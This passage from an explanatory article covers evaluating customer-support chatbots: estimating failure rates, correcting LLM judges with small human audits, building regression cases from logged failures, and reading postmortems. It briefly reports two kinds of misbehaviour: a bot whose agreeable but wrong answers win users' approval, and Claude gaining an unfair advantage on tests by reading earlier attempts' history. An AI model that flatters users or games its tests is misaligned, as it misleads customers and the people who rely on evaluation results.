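Sound conversations on the lists push the estimate the other way, making it too high. Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to estimate how many defects a code or design inspection missed, treating each inspector's list as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that when one of the two lists is complete and correct, false entries on the other multiply the estimate by 1 divided by that list's precision. An operator that skipped the review and used all 340 thumbs-downs and 295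 escalations, with the same overlap of six, would estimate about 16,700 failures.

If one of the lists were a random sample, the lists would be independent, but an operator with such a sample can estimate the failure rate from it directly. Without one, capture–recapture is best used as a rough warning. A small overlap between two lists of confirmed failures suggests that both channels miss many failures, while a large overlap is only weak evidence that they catch most of them.

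### Correcting an LLM judge with a small audit

An LLM judge can label all 100,000 conversations cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of failures and 4% of sound conversations. It then flags 7,800 conversations, which gives an estimated failure rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 5%.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction for the whole data set and subtract the average error in the labelled part, which they call the rectifier:

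estimated rate = judge's rate overall − (judge's rate in the audit − true rate in the audit).

Suppose reviewers audit a random 500 conversations and, by chance, find 30 failures (6%) instead of the expected 25. The judge flagged 46 of the same 500 (9.2%), so it overstated the audited failure rate by 3.2 points. Subtracting this from 7.8% gives 4.6%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six scientific problems and compared how many human labels they needed to reach a conclusion with and without it. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with the method and 449 without it. Showing that the Amazon had lost forest took 21 instead of 35. The proportional saving was smaller for a question about health insurance, which took 5,569 labels instead of 6,653. When they treated the predictions as correct, the resulting intervals missed the true value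 on all six problems.

The method doesn't always save labels. In the bot example, the judge is wrong about 4.8% of conversations. A useless judge that never flagged anything would be wrong about 5%, so correcting this judge's errors takes nearly as much auditing as measuring the failures directly. *PPI++* (2023) notes that when predictions are poor, the original method can even do worse than the human labels alone. It solves this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

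estimated rate = true rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the audit).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.5. The judge flagged a higher share of conversations in the audit (9.2%) than overall (7.8%), which suggests that the audit happened to contain more bad conversations than usual. The formula therefore lowers the estimate from 6% to 6 + 0.5 × (7.8 − 9.2) = 5.3%.

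| Method | Estimate from this audit | Typical margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 6.0% | ±1.9 points |
| Judge corrected for its error rates | 4.1% | ±2.4 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 4.6% | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 5.3% | ±1.5 points |

The second row shows the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older correction from medical testing. It uses the audit to estimate how often the judge flags failures (r) and sound conversations (f), then calculates (0.078 − f) / (r − f). It does badly here because the audit contains only about 25 failures from which to estimate r, and dividing by r − f magnifies every error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this estimator in large samples. Choi and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on multiple-choice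 questions and found that it needed fewer human labels than direct auditing in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with another model. It never needed fewer on questions that included images.

Arawjo applies PPI++ to LLM judges and gives a formula for how many human labels a corrected audit is worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

Here n is the number of audited conversations, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the reviewers'. In the example, ρ² is 0.38, so the 500 audited conversations are worth about 806. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. He also suggests at least 30 human labels, but an operator with a 5% failure rate needs far more because 30 conversations would contain only one or two failures.

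The audited conversations must be a random sample. If the operator reused its 340 reviewed thumbs-downs, it would learn only how the judge errs on conversations that users disliked, and the correction would be wrong for the rest. Arawjo adds that developers must not tune the judge on the audited conversations, because the judge would then appear more accurate than it is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation also assume a fixed sampling plan. An operator that keeps changing which conversations it audits as results come in needs a newer variant of the method.

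High agreement between judge and reviewers doesn't remove the need for a correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations with a strongly biased judge, agreement was excellent (a kappa of 0.81), yet 37% of tests on the uncorrected labels found a difference that did not exist. In another demonstration, scores from a judge that favoured long answers showed no difference between an assistant's normal replies and plainer, shorter ones. After a correction based on 15 human labels for each version, the plainer version was ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Arawjo built these data so that the judge's bias would almost exactly hide the improvement, so they show that such a mistake can happen but don't measure how often it does.

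For the same reason, an operator needs a new audit for each version of its bot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When the paper applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong one with high statistical confidence.

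Rare failures are even harder for a judge because, as Dobi and colleagues warn, most of the conversations it flags will be false alarms. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of the bot's conversations without a serious failure as serious failures, it produces 998 false alarms alongside at most 200 real cases.

The formula also works with thumbs-downs or escalations in place of the judge. The audit corrects for self-selection bias, but self-selection still leaves both signals very weakly correlated with failure. The squared correlation is about 0.01 for thumbs-downs and 0.02 for escalations. In an audit of 500 conversations, adding the thumbs-downs helps about as much as auditing five more conversations, and adding the escalations helps about as much as auditing 13 more, compared with roughly 300 more for the judge.

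## Turning logged failures into evaluation cases

Once reviewers have confirmed a failure, the operator can fix its cause and keep the conversation as a test for later versions of the bot. But a log entry contains personal details, may repeat a fault the operator has already recorded, and doesn't include what the bot should have done. Turning it into an evaluation case takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can lead the operator to score a wrong answer as correct.

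### Collecting failures

Anthropic's January 2026 guide suggests a first set of 20 to 50 cases, taken from the support queue and bug tracker. That is enough because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. A mature product needs more cases, and harder ones, to detect smaller changes. The guide suggests prioritizing the failures that affect users most. The headphones ticket qualifies because the bot may have promised 60 days to every customer who asked.

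The guide also lists the weaknesses of user feedback: it is sparse, self-selected, skewed toward severe problems, short on explanations and not automated. Relying mainly on users to catch faults also exposes them to harm, as when the shop learned of its error only after it had turned a customer away.

In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on AI evaluation, advise reading conversations before writing any tests, a process they call error analysis. Someone who knows the product reads each conversation and notes what went wrong, then groups the notes into types of failure and counts them. They keep reading until new conversations reveal no new types. Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 conversations per round, with a new round every two to four weeks and 10 to 20 conversations a week in between.

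They recommend starting with a random sample of conversations. To find failures faster, reviewers can read conversations that led to negative feedback, tickets or escalations, conversations that were unusually long or slow, and samples from each topic or user group. A language model can help sort the notes, but they warn against letting it do the first reading, because it might file repeated complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, and nobody would notice that the bot had become slow.

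Not every failure needs a test. If the bot writes long replies because nobody told it to be brief, Husain and Shankar would change the instructions first and build an automated check only if the problem persists.

Filters can also remove useful cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an evaluation set drawn from a production support queue. It started with 333 tickets that both an AI agent and a person had answered, and filtering reduced them to 192. The filters removed requests for routine actions, very short answers, and seven tickets that the agent had rightly declined to answer. The remaining set can be used to compare the quality of substantial answers, but not to test whether the agent declines to answer when it should.

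If a human agent took over the chat, the record should continue to the end of the case. Husain and Shankar recommend logging why the bot handed over the chat, what information it passed on, how long the user waited and what the human agent did.

### Removing personal data and duplicates

Gupta and colleagues at Nubank built their evaluation data from support conversations. They first removed or masked names and other direct identifiers and redacted sensitive financial fields. The bank also limits who can see the data and for how long.

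The shop has to replace the name and order number of the customer who bought the headphones in the chat, the ticket and the screenshot. It must keep the facts that determine the answer, including the opened box and the time since purchase. Deleting every date would hide that she came back after the deadline. Shifting all the dates by the same number of days preserves the intervals and protects her identity better than leaving the dates unchanged.

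Next, the shop looks for duplicates. Suppose it finds 12 more conversations in which the same help page led the bot to promise 60 days. If all 13 went into a set of 50 cases, correcting that one page would raise the score by 26 percentage points. The shop should keep one case and record that it stands for 13 conversations.

Two failures should count as duplicates only if they have the same cause. If the bot told another customer she had 60 days because it treated her opened box as sealed, correcting the help page wouldn't fix that error, so her conversation needs its own case.

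### Finding the first wrong turn

The headphones conversation contains one wrong reply. If the customer had asked for the exact deadline, the bot would probably have added 60 days to the delivery date and given a second wrong answer. Husain and Shankar advise annotating only the first failure in a conversation at the start, because fixing it often fixes the later ones.

They also suggest reproducing the failure in the simplest possible form. The shop can ask the bot, in a new chat, how long a customer has to return opened headphones. If it still answers 60 days, the earlier messages didn't cause the error and the case needs only that question. If the error appears only in context, the case should contain the real conversation before the wrong reply, and the new version writes a reply in its place. The case should leave out the customer's later messages because she was responding to the old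 bot.

Software is not yet reliable at finding the first mistake, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in systems of several AI agents, found the exact step in 46.0% of automatically generated records and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. It identified the right agent more often, in 68% and 73% of records respectively. An operator could use such a tool to suggest where to start reading, but a person should confirm the step.

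An evaluation case must identify the wrong reply unambiguously. *CARE* uses the request's identifier and the exact logged text. It does not accept a description such as "the third assistant turn", because the turn count can change when someone merges messages or removes a greeting.

### Restoring what the bot knew

The bot's answer depended on its instructions, the customer's order and what its tools returned that day. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends saving this evidence, since a later lookup may return a different value. CARE likewise leaves out policy revisions made after the incident.

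There are two main ways to rerun a conversation, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock and live replay. In a mock replay, the new model receives the recorded tool results. In a live replay, the system calls its tools again and may get different results because the world has changed. Neither repeats the original run exactly if the operator rents its model from another company. As *NovaFabric* (2026) points out, such models change over time, so running the same prompt a month later is a new experiment.

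The text of the conversation may not be enough to reproduce a failure if the bot can take actions. A bot that has already issued a refund should behave differently from one that has only discussed it. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) therefore saves tool and memory state along with the dialogue. The video-editing company Descript already has a system that tests each new model on real user projects in under six hours (Zhu and Arasanipalai, *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, 2026).

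Restoring the headphones conversation reveals a difficulty. Suppose the log shows that the bot's search returned only the outdated help page. A new version that received the same page would have no way of knowing that the policy allowed 30 days, so it would fail the case however good it was. The shop can write two cases instead:

- **Live case.** The bot answers the question using the current help pages and must say 30 days. The case fails if the old page comes back or another page contradicts the policy.
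- **Frozen case.** The bot receives both the outdated page and the policy, each with its date, and must follow the policy. The conflict is invented, so the case's label should say so.

### Stating the right behaviour and writing a grader

In both cases, the reply passes if it tells the customer that opened headphones can be returned within 30 days and doesn't promise a longer period. This criterion comes from the shop's policy, so it doesn't change if the customer says thanks or the shop later grants a refund out of goodwill.

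Anthropic advises that the bot should be able to work out from the task everything the grader checks. If the grader requires a mention of the receipt but nothing tells the bot to mention it, a good reply that omits it will fail.

In *Multi-Turn Chat Evals*, Husain recommends grading each conversation pass or fail with a written reason, because the reviewer must then decide what success means. Anthropic prefers partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support bot that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. An operator can follow both recommendations by giving each part its own pass-or-fail check.

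Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and with a language model where necessary, and having people check the results. Code that only searched for "30 days" would pass the reply "You have 60 days, not 30 days" and fail one that correctly gave the deadline as 4 May. To limit the judges' blind spots described earlier, the shop could ask an LLM judge only what return period the reply gives, and have code compare the answer with the policy. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" instead of guessing.

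Graders can mark correct answers wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

A reference solution is an answer known to be right. The shop runs the grader on the reference solution, "You can return opened headphones within 30 days", which must pass, and on the bot's original reply, which must fail. Many candidate cases may fail such checks. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) builds tests from past software faults. Of its 522 candidates, 394 ran on both versions of the program, and only 172 passed the check for capturing a real regression.

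Passing a test once is weak evidence that a failure is fixed, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A bot that gives the right return period nine times out of ten has only a 59% chance of passing five times in a row. For products whose users expect consistent behaviour, Anthropic recommends measuring whether the model passes every run.

Labelling the conversation by its thumbs-up would have skipped all this work and produced a case that is exactly backwards.

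| | Case built from the thumbs-up | Case built from the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 60 days | 30 days |
| Old bot, which answers 60 days | Pass | Fail |
| Corrected bot, which answers 30 days | Fail | Pass |

### Checking with two experts and adding the opposite case

Anthropic considers a case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. For the headphones case, the shop can give two support agents the policy and several replies, including the reference solution and the original reply, and ask each agent to pass or fail every reply. If one agent passes "about a month" and the other fails it, the criterion needs rewording.

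Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to let a single expert decide, because this avoids conflicts and delays. That is sensible for discovering what goes wrong, but a case that may block releases for years justifies a second reader, because whoever wrote a criterion is the least likely to notice that it is vague.

Expert review can take considerable time. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that reviewers needed about 24 to 36 minutes per case. At 30 minutes per case, two experts who each reviewed the same 50 cases would spend a combined 50 hours. Short chats should take less time, because these reviewers compared a voice conversation, a text conversation and an ideal version, and traced every speech-recognition error. The study used three reviewers and sent cases with high disagreement to a fourth, more senior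 one. A simple majority vote would have decided those cases without showing why the reviewers disagreed.

The last step is to add a case in which the opposite behaviour is right. A team that tests only whether a model searches the web when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it found that it also needed questions Claude should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple.

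Suppose the shop accepts sealed headphones for 60 days. The opposite case can start with the same question, "How long do I have to return these headphones?", but when the bot asks, the customer says she hasn't opened the box. A bot that has learned to tell everyone 30 days will fail this case. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) uses many such pairs, which share an opening message but differ in the customer's details and the right outcome. It also tests both sides of a limit, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. The shop could similarly test returns on days 30 and 31.

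### How well Nubank's offline tests predicted live results

Nubank followed most of these steps for its card-delivery bot. Three analysts labelled each sample, and the majority vote decided the label. Gupta and colleagues then used 40% of the samples to tune an LLM judge's instructions, 30% to choose between versions and 30% for a final test. A stronger model read the judge's errors and the analysts' written reasons, then proposed better instructions. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the analysts in the final test.

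| Criterion | Always choosing the commoner label | Hand-written instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Checking the customer's input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking the delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Tuning helped on every criterion, but the best result, for checking the customer's input, is uncertain because the test set was small. That criterion had only 90 samples, 27 of which were used in the final test. The judge was right on 24 of the 27, while always choosing the more common label would have been right on 21. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points; the paper's interval of ±0.00 covers only the variation between repeated runs. On delivery data, the tuned judge still disagreed with the analysts about more than one sample in four.

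The paper also compares judges with one another. On the card-reissue criterion, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version rose from 0 to 0.745 after tuning, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. The new instructions were therefore clear enough for different models to apply in the same way, though models that agree can still share a mistake.

To test whether offline scores predicted live results, the bank compared successive versions of the bot with the original. The two versions with the largest offline gains, which had 20 to 25 points fewer failures, raised the customer survey score by 37 points. A version with almost no offline gain barely changed the survey score. The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the main text.

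The evidence supports using such tests to choose between versions of one bot, with some reservations. The bank had already used the offline scores to reject weak versions, so nobody knows how the rejected versions would have done with customers. The bot also gained tools and instructions over time, which could have improved both scores.

The size of one bot's offline gain is a poor guide to how much another bot's survey score will rise. Nubank's debt-management bot reduced failures by only 3.5 points offline, but its survey score rose by 40 points. The credit-limit bot reduced two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points, and its survey score rose by 4.5 points.

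### When users noticed faults that Anthropic's tests had missed

Anthropic has published two postmortems about periods when users reported worse answers but its own evaluations didn't show the problem. The first covers August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers had been posting examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that the company was deliberately limiting its models.

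The cause was three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output, and the third was in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's code for its chips. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the bugs affecting Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the faults.

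The reports were hard to act on because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes two more reasons from the postmortem: Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations missed them, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic could therefore learn from a Reddit complaint that something was wrong but have no conversation to replay.

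Rare faults are also hard to detect from an overall score. A bug that spoils 1% of a bot's answers would remove about five passes from a set of 500 cases, but a bot that normally passes 90% can vary by up to 13 passes between runs by chance. If the tests run on servers that the bug doesn't affect, it won't remove any. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy.

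The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), traces complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What the tests had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter delays |
| Clearing old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing, although a bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
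| An instruction to write shorter text | 16 to 20 April | No decline in the tests before release |

Users reported problems through a feedback command inside the product and posted examples online. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback, and its staff could not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments obscured the memory bug, which took more than a week to trace. Anthropic credits the eventual fixes to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

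The three changes involved different kinds of evaluation failure. Tests had detected the downside of reducing the reasoning, but Anthropic misjudged how users would weigh it against speed. A useful evaluation case for the memory bug would have to restore a session idle for more than an hour, then ask a question that depended on earlier reasoning. Replaying only the text of the chat would miss the bug. The instruction to write less needed a wider set of tests. When Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran more evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

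Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. For changes that could reduce the model's intelligence, it adds a trial period and a gradual rollout. More of its staff will also use the same version as the public.

### Why one evaluation set is not enough

An evaluation set built from escalations can't show how often the bot fails in ordinary use, for the reasons given earlier. It may not even show whether a new version is better overall.

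Suppose a bot fails in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations. A new version fixes 40% of those failures but fails in 3% of the 95,000 conversations that used to go well. On a set of saved failures, the new version looks much better because its pass rate rises from zero to 40%. But in live use, failures rise from 5,000 to 5,850.

Saved failures can also make an unchanged bot look better. Suppose the bot answers certain questions wrongly half the time, at random. If the operator saves 100 of these questions after the bot gets them wrong and runs the same bot on them again, it will answer about 50 correctly. To measure an improvement, the operator has to run both the old and new versions on the set several times each.

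The same reservations apply to sets built from dislikes, such as UXBench. Sets built from thumbs-ups are flawed in a different way, because they reward agreeableness. For the invented version B described earlier, 22% of answers with a thumbs-up were wrong, mostly in ways that customers liked. If a shop used 100 of version B's thumbs-up answers as references, a bot that repeated them would score 100% and one that always told the truth would score 78%. The shop would prefer the agreeable bot, much as OpenAI's ratings-based test favoured the GPT-4o update. A thumbs-up can still help a reviewer find examples of good answers, if someone checks them first.

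An operator therefore needs separate sets for separate purposes.

| | Regression set | Random-sample set | Severe-failure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that old faults stay fixed | Estimate how often the bot fails | Look for serious harm |
| Source | Fixed failures and their opposite cases | Conversations drawn at random from all traffic | Confirmed serious failures and variations on them |
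| Expected pass rate | Close to 100% | Whatever the bot achieves | 100%, with a person reading every failure |
| What to report | Cases that have started to fail | A percentage with its margin of error | Each failure individually |
| When to run it | After every change | Before a release, with a new sample regularly | Before a release, several times per case |

Husain and Shankar suggest running at least 100 cases after every change, mostly with checks in code to keep costs down. They also warn that a team whose system passes every test is probably not challenging it, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. But Anthropic expects a system to pass almost all of its regression set. A team can follow both recommendations by keeping unfixed failures in a separate set of hard cases, which Anthropic calls a capability evaluation, and moving them to the regression set once the bot handles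 them reliably.

A clean regression run doesn't rule out new faults. *AdaT²* (2026) planted eight faults in each of two customer-service bots by reversing some of their policies. Its generated tests caught all eight in the airline bot but only four in the retail bot. The missed faults included a reversed rule about transferring customers to a human agent.

Reviewers must label the random sample by the same standard as the other sets. If some conversations were more likely to be selected than others, the operator must weight the results as described earlier.

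An average is of little use for severe failures, because ninety-nine passes don't make up for one reply that discloses another customer's address. Even a case that passes 20 times in a row could still fail up to about 14% of the time. People should also check the LLM judge's verdicts. Singh and colleagues found that, on telecom conversations, humans gave scores three to six times as high as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did on two safety measures.

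### Source labels

Each case needs a label recording where it came from. For the headphones, the label would include the support ticket, the date and version of the original answer, the policy version, the number of duplicates and the names of the two reviewers. The label for a case from the random sample should also include its chance of being selected. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) also records the model, prompt and policy used in each test run, so a team can tell which change preceded a new failure.

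Without labels, a combined score can change even if the bot stays the same. Suppose a bot passes 190 of 200 random cases, all 100 regression cases and 30 of 50 severe ones, for a combined score of 91.4%. If the operator adds another 100 fixed failures to the regression set and the bot passes them all, the score rises to 93.3%, although the bot still fails 20 severe cases.

### Keeping test cases out of training

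Once a bot has learned the answer to a case, passing that case no longer shows whether the bot has learned a general skill. This can happen without retraining the model. If a developer reads the headphones case and adds "opened headphones: 30 days" to the bot's instructions, the bot will pass that case but may still give the wrong period for opened speakers. To check for this, the shop can hide the speakers case from the developers while they work on the fix.

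An operator should keep duplicates together when dividing its cases between development and testing. If six of the 13 conversations about the 60-day page were in the development set and seven in the test set, the test would mostly measure whether the bot had retained the correction. Splitting the cases by cause, rather than splitting individual conversations at random, avoids this.

Companies that use outside models can contractually prohibit suppliers from training on their data, as Nubank does. The test environment can also leak answers. Anthropic recommends starting each attempt in a clean environment because it found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

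### Retiring stale cases

If the shop extends its return period for opened boxes to 45 days, a bot that answers correctly will start to fail the live headphones case. The case's label shows which policy it depends on, so the shop can find the case and change the expected answer. The frozen case remains valid because it supplies the policy the bot must follow. If the shop stops selling a product or offering a service, it should retire the related cases but keep copies so that it can interpret old scores.

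A case that every version passes is still worth keeping because it may catch a fault that returns. The operator can run it less often if the tests become slow or expensive. But it can't measure further improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks.

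Someone has to be responsible for this work. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing system, while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases. Staff also regularly read transcripts of failed attempts, because a failure may come from the bot, the grader or an outdated criterion.
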